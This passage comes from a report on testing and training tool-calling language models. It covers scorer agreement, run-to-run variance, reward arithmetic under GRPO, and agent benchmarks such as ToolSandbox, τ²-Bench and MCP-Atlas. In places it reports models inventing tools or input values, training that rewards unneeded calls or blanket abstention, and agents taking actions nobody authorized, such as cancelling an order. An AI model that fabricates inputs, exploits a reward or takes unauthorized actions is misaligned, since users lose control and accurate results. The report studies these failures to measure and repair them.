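| Less common | 75 | 50 | 875 | 95% | 0.72 |
| Rare | 9 | 50 | 941 | 95% | 0.24 |

Soni attributes the low kappa to the label's rarity, which is plausible given the arithmetic. But the raw agreement is misleading too. In the last row, 59 responses received the label from at least one rater, and the raters agreed on only nine of them, so a tester should read the other 50.

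It's surprising that the raters disagreed about unnecessary tool use, because Soni defines it as any executed call on a control task and the judges' instructions repeat this rule. A program can check the log for such calls, so a team has no reason to have judges vote on them. Judges are more useful for deciding whether an answer reflects the tool's result. The rule-based program sometimes marked a correct paraphrase as a failure on that question, and the average clean tool use score rose from 71% to 75% when the judges' votes counted.

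Agreement among judges also can't show that a label is right. Soni told both judges that control tasks need no tool. If a control task did need one, the judges could agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Random variation

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times without changing the setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the model had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The scores therefore varied at least as much as they would if no task were reliably easy or hard for the model. Two runs of the same setup could easily differ by ten points.

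Both the model and the judge contributed to this variation. The model could act differently in each run, and the benchmark had a language model write new criteria for every task before judging it. To separate the two effects, a team can judge one saved set of responses several times, then run the model several times and judge every run by the same criteria.

Scores on other tests vary less between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran five models on BFCL with ten random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices), single-turn scores hardly changed. Multi-turn scores moved by up to about three points, because a small early difference can affect every later step. These results cover broad groups of tasks, though, so scores in a small no-call category could still vary more.

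### When the right action is disputed

After all these checks, people may still disagree about whether a tool call was inappropriate. Whether a model needs to search depends on what information it already has, and whether it should guess a missing detail or ask about it depends on the user. A regular customer who always books a table for four may be annoyed if the model asks how many people are coming, while a new customer would be more annoyed by a wrong booking.

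A test can use fixed labels, which are the same for every model, or relative labels like those of Cheng and colleagues, which depend on what the tested model can do unaided. A third option is to give each action a cost and score the expected result. Suppose a search costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs $1. Without searching, model A is right 97% of the time and model B 60%. After searching, both are right 98% of the time.

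| How the test judges a search | Model A searches | Model B searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label: no search needed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Relative label: needed if the model fails at least once in ten tries | Usually wrong | Right |
| Relative label: needed if the model fails more than half its tries | Wrong | Usually wrong |
| Graded cost | Loses 1 cent | Gains 36 cents |

Fixed labels make models easy to compare and suit cases where a rule decides the right answer, such as when the shop forbids a refund. They work badly here because they penalise model B for a search it needed.

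Relative labels take the model's knowledge into account, but the result depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues used the first of the two cut-offs in the table, and the second resembles the one Zeng, You and colleagues used for school mathematics. The two cut-offs usually lead to opposite verdicts on model B. Luck matters too, since model A has a 26% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. Each model also gets a different set of no-call cases, so two models' over-calling rates may not be comparable. Relative labels also can't settle whether a model should ask the user or guess, because a model's knowledge of facts doesn't show what the user wants.

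Graded costs can handle both questions. If a wrong booking costs $10 and the model's guess is right 95% of the time, guessing costs 50 cents on average. The model should ask first if the user would pay less than that to avoid the question. But somebody has to choose the costs. A shop can estimate them from its own records, but a public benchmark serves users with very different costs. Its maintainers could publish results for several sets of costs and let readers choose the set closest to their own.

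A shop can combine the methods, using fixed labels for requests that its policy settles and costs for the rest. If two people who know the policy disagree about a request, the test should accept either action. Deleting every disputed request would be simpler, but could leave only easy cases in the category.

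## Why does training produce failures in one category, and what does repair cost?

If a team has checked its test and the model still calls tools when it shouldn't, the next place to look is the training. The simplest possible cause is too few examples in which the model should not call a tool.

### A shortage of examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the responses in example conversations. Ross and colleagues report that most public collections for tool use have many examples where the right response to a prompt that offers tools is a call, and far fewer where it is something else. Glaive v2 is the only public collection they know of that includes requests with no suitable tool or with missing information. Two other popular collections, APIGen and Hermes, have neither. A model could reproduce all the calls in such a collection by learning to call a tool whenever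 the prompt lists any, without checking whether the tool fits.

Imbalance alone doesn't always produce wrong calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually benefit from running Python code. In one run, they put a meaningless web index number in front of every factual question. They then put the same number in front of school mathematics problems, where a search is useless. The model's search rate on those problems was 40.1% with the number and 0.9% without it.

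The reverse experiment had a different result. When the researchers marked the mathematics questions with text that suggests programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, Python calls on factual questions hardly increased. The imbalance was the same in both experiments, but the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions and barely changed on the mathematics. In these runs, the model formed a false association only with a tool it had learned to use well. The meaning of the marker also mattered, since programming text in front of the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A model may therefore need more testing for over-calling as it gets better at using a tool.

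### When calling is the best bet

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a model answer, so the result depends on what each action earns. Let *p* be the probability that a request requires a tool, judged from the information in the prompt, and let *c* be the probability that a needed call succeeds. Suppose a successful call earns 1, correct restraint earns 1, and any mistake earns 0. Calling then earns *pc* on average and restraint earns 1 − *p*, so calling is the better action when

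*pc* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If 80% of needed tool calls succeed, the model should call a tool only when the request is more than 56% likely to need one.

Suppose the reward scores only calls, so restraint earns nothing. Calling still earns *pc*, which is more than zero whenever a tool might be needed. The threshold disappears, and the best policy is to call every time. An unneeded call earns zero, the same as restraint, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

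A small reward for restraint brings back only a low threshold. If restraint earns *r*, calling is better when *p* > *r*/(*r* + *c*).

| Chance that a needed call succeeds | Threshold if restraint earns 1 | If it earns 0.1 | If it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 17% | 0% |

The mix of training examples also matters. If a model can't yet tell which requests require a tool, *p* is the share of call cases in the training data. With 60% call cases and an 80% success rate, calling every time yields an average reward of 0.48, and never calling yields 0.40. The model therefore does better by always calling, even though it would get full credit for correctly not calling. It can get a higher reward only by learning to tell the cases apart. The AWS run had such a mix, and its reward gave zero for an unneeded call.

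Real rewards can favour calls in less obvious ways. For requests that require a call, the reward in *MATCH* (2026) penalises missing calls but not surplus ones, so the model can add guesses without lowering its reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward that gives 1 for making no call when none is appropriate and 0 otherwise, which restores the threshold. But like BFCL's irrelevance rule, this reward doesn't depend on what the model does instead of calling, so it can't teach the model whether to ask, decline or answer.

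### Groups that carry no signal

Even a fair reward can leave a category untrained. Many tool-calling projects, including several below, use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in the AWS run, a program scores a group of responses to each prompt, often eight. Each response's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal. Liu and colleagues call such prompts "zero-variance prompts".

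The following argument is derived mathematically, not from experiments. Suppose a request should get a refusal, and the model calls a tool in all eight responses. All eight earn zero, so none is above average and training has nothing to reinforce. The group gives a training signal only if the model refrains at least once and calls at least once. If it refrains with probability *q*, independently each time, the chance that a group of eight includes both outcomes is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸ − *q*⁸.

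| How often the model refrains | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

When one response in a group of eight is a refusal and the other seven are calls, the refusal gets a large advantage, 2.65, and each call gets −0.38. Training can therefore teach restraint quickly once the model produces some refusals, but the first ones may take a long time to appear. Meanwhile, the cases that require a call reinforce calling, which may make refusals even rarer.

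The average reward can rise throughout. If 60% of the prompts are call cases and success on them goes from 50% to 90%, the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.54 even if the model fails all the remaining prompts.

The problem is smaller if the model already avoids some unneeded calls before reinforcement learning begins, which is one reason to include no-call examples in the fine-tuning. If the reward gives points for a well-formed call, eight unneeded calls may earn different rewards, but training then favours the best-formed call and still doesn't teach the model to avoid unneeded ones.

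### Experiments on missing signals

Some training methods discard groups of responses that provide no training signal. *STAR* (2026), which trains very small models to call functions, drops any group whose responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong. This saves computing time, but it doesn't help with prompts the model always gets wrong. A developer could find a neglected category by logging the share of its groups that contain both right and wrong responses.

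Other methods create variety deliberately. *RC-GRPO* (2026) finds that GRPO can stall when earlier fine-tuning has made a model's responses too uniform. Its remedy lets developers control the variety within each group of responses, and it improved results on BFCL V4 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The closest test of the derivation is in *Learning When Not to Act*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026). They found that ordinary training groups contained very few responses without a tool call, and so gave little evidence of whether the model could have managed without tools. They therefore made the model produce at least two of every 16 responses without tools. They also reduced the reward for extra calls, mainly on questions the model usually got right, and gave some parts of each response more weight in training.

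With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on four sets of knowledge questions rose from 46.8 under ordinary GRPO to 51.6, while calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, however, the model still averaged 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under GRPO, even though the original model had solved 90.2% of those problems without a tool. The method reduced repeated searches, but there is little sign that the model learned not to use the tool on easy problems. The comparison with GRPO also changes three things at once, so it can't show how much the tool-free responses contributed.

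### The opposite collapse

A missing signal can also leave a model stuck abstaining on every question. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) studies a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). But if answering every question would give a negative average reward, training can push the model toward abstaining on all of them, including those it could answer. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened within ten training steps. The average reward rises from below zero toward zero as the model abstains more, so the training curve looks like progress.

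GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose seven responses in a group abstain and one is wrong. The wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 4.5. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, the model learns as if the penalty were 1, which moves the threshold to 50%. The threshold should have been 82% with a penalty of 4.5 and 9% with a penalty of 0.1.

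This may explain a result in *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains models to search for evidence. With a penalty of only 0.1, models trained with ordinary GRPO abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation kept the penalty meaningful.

Neither study measures unneeded tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If a shop penalises a wrongful refund 50 times as heavily as an unneeded order look-up, ordinary GRPO may still treat the two mistakes alike, because when a group has only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages.

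### Does reinforcement learning increase over-calling?

Many training runs reward only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model made ten tool calls or none. In their study of tool overuse, Zeng and colleagues show that a call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the call's relative penalty. When there is no penalty, an improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough.

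After training this way on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B increased its tool use on competition problems from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds per problem. But the larger Qwen2.5-32B became more selective under the same kind of reward. Its calls per problem fell from 1.0 to 0.5 on GSM8K but rose from 1.4 to 3.2 on the much harder AIME 2024 competition.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested no-call cases directly. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. One version of the prompt offered no tools, and the other offered an irrelevant one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with and without a requirement to reason before acting.

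| Model | Reward on the training task | Invented a tool when none was offered | Invented or misused a tool when an irrelevant one was offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |

The model trained with reasoning also improved on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, from 13.6% to 23.5%. A team that tracked only those tasks and the training reward would have seen both improve and missed the failure. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised both error rates, so an excess of tool-calling examples can't be the whole explanation.

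Yin and colleagues attribute most of the effect to reasoning. Their comparison points that way, but the model trained with reasoning also learned the task much better. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the model trained without reasoning. Some of the extra over-calling may therefore come from greater skill with tools, as in the experiment with the web index number. Switching reasoning on in an already trained model gives a cleaner comparison but weaker evidence. For Qwen3-8B, errors with an irrelevant tool rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. The other three differences in the Qwen3 models were under five points, small enough to be due to chance.

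Reinforcement learning can also improve restraint. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained four small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. Half came from a collection that includes requests that the model should answer directly. The reward depended on the format of each response, the choice of tool and every argument.

| Model | Correct calls, before and after | Irrelevance, before and after |
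|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.0% → 78.0% | 82.5% → 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.5% → 81.6% | 56.0% → 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% → 86.2% | 62.7% → 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4% → 74.4% | 66.1% → 62.2% |

Irrelevance scores rose for the two models that could already make a fair number of correct calls and fell for the two that could make hardly any. The latter two may have scored high at first because they could not write a readable call.

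The training algorithm also affected results when the data and reward stayed the same. With PPO, an older method that doesn't compare responses within a group, Qwen2.5-7B's irrelevance score fell to 52.9%. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning to the GRPO runs, the score dropped from 56.4% to 4.5% for the 1.5B model and from 84.9% to 71.2% for the 3B model, but rose slightly for Llama. This partly supports the link between reasoning and over-calling.

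### When training suppresses calls

Studies of models that examine images with tools, for example by zooming in on a detail, often find that the models use the tools too rarely. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), models trained with GRPO used a tool in only about 20% to 35% of responses. Every response that used a tool was wrong on about 40% of questions, while every response without a tool was wrong on 25%. When a group of responses to the same question contains failed tool calls and successful direct answers, GRPO makes tool calls less likely, even if the model would eventually have learned to use the tool well.

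The threshold formula is consistent with this. When the success rate *c* is low, calling a tool is usually not worthwhile, so training that starts with an unreliable tool user can reduce calls. The same kind of reward can therefore lead to over-calling in one model and under-calling in another.

Developers sometimes respond by rewarding tool calls, which can lead to unnecessary ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct responses that include a call. For Qwen2.5-VL, this increased calls both on questions the model couldn't solve alone and on those it could. Frequent calling can also continue after the reward ends. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model first rewarded for using tools still made three to five calls per question in a second stage that rewarded only accuracy. A model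 rewarded only for accuracy from the start made about one.

A model can make fewer tool calls without getting better at judging when it needs them. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) reports that training on final answers alone cut calls by a third and raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but 82.1% of the remaining calls were spurious by the paper's measure.

### Putting a price on each call

If models over-call tools because calls carry no penalty, an obvious repair is to add one. Zeng and colleagues gave a right answer a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer −1 regardless of calls. Under this rule, one call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least about 2.6% of its current value. If the model is right 90% of the time without the tool, the call has to raise that to at least 92.3%. If the model is right 20% of the time, 20.5% is enough. The penalty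 therefore discourages calls most on problems the model can already solve.

A penalty on tool calls can also create a training signal where there was none. If all the responses in a group are right, a reward for correctness alone gives them the same score, whether or not they call a tool. With the penalty, a response with one call earns 0.95 and a response with none earns 1. GRPO's formula then magnifies this small gap into a full-sized advantage. But if every response makes the same number of calls, there is still no signal.

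The researchers continued training two models that had already learned under the outcome-only reward. The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with a price | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
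| 32B, with a price | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The 7B model stopped making most of its tool calls on the easy problems without losing accuracy. Its accuracy drop on AIME 2024 was about one problem in 30, which could be chance or a real loss on problems where the tool helps.

A flat penalty on tool calls ignores how many calls a task requires. The reward in *Synthesize and Reward* instead penalizes only calls beyond 1.5 times the number in the reference solution, so a model can make six calls without penalty on a four-call task. Removing the penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points, so in this case discouraging extra calls improved performance.

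Yang and colleagues penalize only unnecessary calls. A language model judges whether each call was needed, and the reward falls by 0.5 if it wasn't. This brought searches on mathematics problems down to almost zero, even with the misleading web index number. Accuracy on the school problems with that number rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The repair depends on an accurate judge, though, because one that often mistook necessary calls for unnecessary ones would teach the model to make too few calls.

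### Adding examples of restraint

A price per call can't teach a model to ask for a missing order number or explain that no tool fits. Ross and colleagues tried to teach these responses directly, using two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Baseline:** fine-tuning on existing public tool-calling data.
- **Added examples:** fine-tuning on the same data plus *When2Call*'s training set, with two examples of calling for every example of asking or declining.
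- **Preference training:** the baseline followed by training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one right and one wrong. The model learns to make the right response more likely than the wrong one.

| Model and training | Correct calls (BFCL) | Irrelevance (BFCL) | *When2Call* accuracy | Chose a call when no tools were offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 57.9% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 16% |
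| 4B, added examples | 51.7% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 4.3% |
| 4B, preference training | 54.0% | 77.4% | 69.1% | 1.9% |
| 8B, baseline | 62.2% | 36.3% | 49.1% | 19% |
| 8B, added examples | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.2% | 7.0% |
| 8B, preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% | 70.0% | 1.2% |

Adding examples lowered the 8B model's score on correct calls by 4.7 points, while preference training did not lower it. Both repairs lowered the 4B model's score, but preference training lowered it less (3.9 points instead of 6.2) and improved performance on irrelevance more.

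Ross and colleagues think that the added examples made the models too cautious. A fine-tuning example shows only the right response, so a model can fit many new refusals by becoming more reluctant to call any tool. The same thing happened when they randomly paired tools with unrelated questions. A preference pair also includes a wrong response to avoid, which may be a refusal when a call is right or a call when a refusal is right. The researchers added an equal number of pairs to protect correct calls. In these, the right response was a correct call and the wrong one was a damaged version, with a required argument missing, a value changed or one of several calls left out.

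This explanation is plausible, but the two repairs also differed in their mix of examples and the order of training, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the pairs.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often requests require a tool call. The added examples raised the 8B model's score on irrelevance by 24.7 points and lowered its score on correct calls by 4.7. If these changes held in use, the repair would increase the total number of correct responses as long as fewer than 84% of requests required a call. Above that share, it would reduce the total, which could be worthwhile only if unneeded calls were the more serious mistake. For the 4B model with preference training, the break-even share is 90%.

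Preference training doesn't always repair a failure with so little loss elsewhere. Yin and colleagues used a related method, direct preference optimization, on the model that had invented tools in 90.2% of cases. The rate fell to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%, and the reward on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing almost half of what reinforcement learning had gained. Instructing the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide reduced the reward much less, but lowered the rate only to 87.5%.

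Yin and colleagues' pairs also protected tool use, by ranking a correct call above an evasive refusal. But they didn't contrast correct calls with damaged ones, which may be one reason performance suffered more than in *When2Call*. Their model was also much worse to begin with. They conclude that reducing these errors unavoidably makes the model less useful, but two repairs on one model aren't enough to show that, and the 8B *When2Call* model is a counterexample.

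Zeng and colleagues took a 32B model that already used tools heavily and trained it to prefer correct solutions with at most one call over solutions with many. Its calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by three points. They tested this only on mathematics with a Python tool, where the model can often answer directly. In a shop, the model may have to choose between issuing a refund and refusing one, so after each repair the team should measure both correct calls and refusals on requests that weren't used in the repair.

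## Does the method carry over to agents that act over many steps?

Testing by category still works for agents that act over many steps, but a category may describe the whole task, one step, or a state that exists only because of earlier actions. For example, an agent handling a refund might identify the customer, look up the order, check its date against the shop's policy, ask for confirmation, issue the refund and report the result. At every step it decides again whether to call a tool.

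| Where the category belongs | Example | When the team can assign it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The customer wants a refund after the deadline | Before the run |
| A step | The customer hasn't given an order number, so the agent should ask | Before the run, if the team fixes the conversation up to that point |
| A state | The refund tool timed out, and the refund may or may not have gone through | Once a run has reached that state |

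In the last example, the agent was right to call the refund tool the first time. Before calling it again, the agent should check the order, because a second call could pay the customer twice.

Categories of this kind make models harder to compare, because some models reach the state more often than others. Suppose the refund tool times out in all 100 tasks of a test. Model A gets as far as the refund in 90 tasks and wrongly repeats it in 18. Model B gets that far in only 30 and wrongly repeats it in nine. B makes half as many mistakes, but it makes them in 30% of the tasks where it reaches the refund, compared with 20% for A. A team can give both models the same number of chances by starting them from a saved conversation in which the refund has just timed out.

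### Scoring the outcome or the decisions

The simplest way to score a long task is to compare the final result with the expected one. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) scores only the agent's final answer because this accepts any route to the goal. But an agent that opened ten other customers' records before issuing the right refund would pass, and an agent that failed at the second step would get the same zero as one that failed at the ninth.

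The alternative is to check only the next action at chosen decision points, which gives every model the same number of examples in each category. But the conversation before each point comes from a run the agent didn't produce, so the test can't measure how the agent handles the consequences of its own choices.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. The agent talks to a simulated user, played by a language model, and uses tools that change a simulated phone. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The agent must turn the service on, find the contact and send the message to the right number. These required events are called milestones, and the agent may reach them in any order that makes sense. Some scenarios also have minefields, events that must not happen. If the agent triggers one, its score for the whole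 run is zero.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task contains 50 decisions where the agent should not call a tool, and it calls one anyway 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong call in the task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Error rate per decision | 10 decisions | 50 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
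| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the chance of an error at 1% over 50 decisions, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 decisions. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 15,000 independent decisions without a mistake. Running 300 whole tasks without a mistake also involves 15,000 decisions and supports the same 1% limit per task. Testing whole tasks is better because it doesn't assume that decisions within a task are independent.

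That assumption can be far off. If the agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and over-calls at every step of it, its average error rate is still 1% per decision, but only 1% of tasks contain an error. If no task contains more than one error, the same average means 50% of tasks contain one. A team should therefore count the tasks with an error directly.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on technical support tasks fell steeply as the tasks required more actions, and were close to zero above seven. An agent that independently got each action right 90% of the time would still complete 43% of tasks with eight actions. The longer tasks were probably also harder at each step, since they combined several faults.

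### What scenario tests found by category

ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios. In its insufficient-information category, Lu and colleagues withhold a tool that the task requires. For example, an agent may be able to calculate the difference between two times but have no way to find the current time. It could only call the calculator with an invented value, so that call is a "minefield", an event that must not occur. GPT-4 made up the time and made the call.

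The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit for milestones.

| Model | Overall | One tool call | Several tool calls | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 82.6 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 48.1 | 9.5 | 76.8 |

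The five models with the best overall scores all scored below 60 when information was insufficient. Mistral 7B scored highest of all 13 models in that category, but Lu and colleagues attribute this to its failure to recognise when a tool call is needed. That explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro less well, since it handled single calls about as well as Claude 3 Opus. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but BFCL's irrelevance cases produced the same pattern for models that rarely made a readable call.

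Grouping tasks by how they depend on the phone's state revealed a different weakness. On tasks where one tool works only after another has changed a setting, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, lower than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (84.5). The larger models tended to call both tools at once instead of waiting for the first call to take effect.

BFCL's multi-turn tasks include categories for a missing function and a missing parameter. The agent can't complete the request at first, so it should say what is missing, then act when the function or value arrives later in the conversation. One such task can catch both an agent that always calls a tool, because it acts too early, and an agent that never calls one, because it fails to act later. A single-turn test would need two separate examples to catch both.

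In τ²-Bench, the category often depends on a written policy. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the rules that the retail and airline agents must follow include limits on cancelling orders and a requirement to confirm exchanges and returns. An agent that skips the confirmation can leave the database in the same state as one that asks. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes the benchmark's scorer as comparing the final database with the expected one, so it would miss this breach. Barres and colleagues also describe a check on the agent's actions, but it detects only missing required actions, not forbidden ones the agent took.

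GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user holds the phone, and the agent must explain what to press. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself, success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. This comparison separates failures to communicate from failures to work out the solution, which the telecom score alone combines.

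The simulated user is another source of error. It made mistakes that kept the agent from completing the task in 13% of the airline conversations that annotators checked, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones. If it makes more of these mistakes in one category than in another, the agent will seem weaker there than it is.

### Unclear requests and faulty results

In a long task, an agent bases each decision on the result of the previous call, so it must also cope with bad results. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this with seven models in *ToolRobustBench*. They started from 48 clean tasks and altered one stage of the process at a time. Each task involves only one call, so the test shows how an agent handles a disturbance but not how disturbances accumulate.

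| What the researchers changed | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.979 | 0.927 to 1.000 |
| The tools' names and descriptions | 0.918 | 0.856 to 0.968 |
| The user's request | 0.773 | 0.700 to 0.809 |
| Execution, such as time-outs | 0.688 | 0.616 to 0.748 |
| The data that the tool returned | 0.455 | 0.319 to 0.568 |

With the four kinds of change weighted equally, the models' overall scores ranged from 0.664 to 0.766. Clean scores were poor predictors of performance in the hardest category, tasks with altered data. Qwen-plus completed every clean task but only 38% of the tasks with altered data, while GPT-5.4-mini failed a few clean tasks but completed 50% of those with altered data.

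Two disturbances together usually lowered success more than either did alone. For five chosen pairs at medium strength, success averaged 45%, compared with 62% for the harder disturbance in each pair alone. A team that tests unclear requests and faulty data separately may therefore overestimate how well its agent handles both at once.

Models scored lowest when part of the returned data was missing, succeeding in only 14% of these cases, but some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test. In a sample of 60 such cases, a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the mildest, 14 of the 20 medium ones and seven of the 20 most severe. The benchmark still scores agents against the original answer, so an agent that reported the data as missing would fail, even when that was the correct response.

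Zheng and colleagues argue that the failures are still real, because people recovered something in 68% of the sampled cases, while the best model succeeded in 28% of all such cases. The comparison favours people because they got credit for partial answers. A fairer design would put the unrecoverable cases in a category where the right action is to decline.

### Sorting tasks before a run and failures after it

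ToolRobustBench assigns its main categories before the run. *MCP-Atlas* instead sorts failures afterwards. Bandi and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that required tools from 36 real services, such as search engines and databases. An agent passed if its final answer covered at least 75% of the facts the task called for. An automated diagnosis then assigned each failed run to one of eleven types. These are the shares of the roughly 6,900 failures diagnosed across all 20 models:

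| Problems with tool calls | Share | Problems with reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool use | 10.5% | Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% | Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% | Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Malformed arguments | 6.9% | Misread a result | 7.6% |
| | | Invented a fact | 4.1% |
| | | Made a logical error | 4.1% |
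| | | Broke a constraint | 1.7% |

The reasoning problems add up to 63.3%, so testing only whether calls are well formed would miss most of what went wrong.

To compare how often models make a given error, we need its share of all tasks, not its share of failures. Stopping too early accounts for 42.8% of failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 17.0% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini failed 21.8% of the tasks and Haiku failed 59.8%. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives similar rates of early stopping, about 9% of all tasks for Gemini and 10% for Haiku.

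That product is still only a rate per task in this test. As with the made-up delivery dates earlier, finding out how often an agent fails in a given situation also requires counting the runs in which it handled that situation well. That count is possible only if the categories are assigned without looking at the agent's mistakes.

Sorting failures afterwards is more useful for choosing a repair. Zheng and colleagues also labelled the first stage at which each failed call went wrong. When GPT-5.4-mini had trouble with altered tool names, showing a clear alias beside each one raised its success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. In a test with unclear requests, many wrong arguments resulted from choosing the wrong tool, and success stayed at 21 of 30 when the model was prompted to reason about its arguments.

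The failure types in *MCP-Atlas* don't include unnecessary calls, and an agent could make a dozen of them and still pass. Every task requires at least two tools, so there are no tasks in which the right action is to call no tools. A team that wanted to measure over-calling would have to add such tasks before the run.

### Generating scenarios from tool descriptions

Writing multi-step scenarios by hand takes a lot of work. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses a language model to generate them from the tools' descriptions. The model first works out what each tool is for. It then writes a request and the expected sequence of calls, makes up the result of each call, and, where there is enough material, divides the task into several turns of conversation. The expected calls are hidden from the agent under test and serve as the answer key.

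The researchers generated 337 scenarios from seven sets of tools. In six of the sets, every tool appeared in at least one scenario, but in the largest, only 36 of 64 did. A second language model gave the scenarios' tool calls an average score of 0.911 out of 1, but it rated the arguments as fully correct in only 42% of the records. If an agent disagrees with the answer key, the key may therefore be wrong. Karumuri and colleagues also warn that the made-up results may contradict each other, because the generator writes them independently. For example, an order number from one call might not match the number in the next.

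Because the generator starts from a sequence of expected calls, it mainly produces tasks where calling tools is correct. The shop could turn some of these into no-call cases by removing a tool the task depends on, as Lu and colleagues did. A person would then need to check that the remaining tools can't do the job.

### Actions the user did not authorize

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to check an order, and the agent cancels it. The call may be well formed and the tool may work, but nobody authorized the cancellation. Unauthorized actions are rare in ordinary use but can cause serious harm, so they need their own category, and the testers need to write down which actions are allowed before the run. A minefield suits this category because a single unauthorized action fails the run, whatever else the agent achieves.

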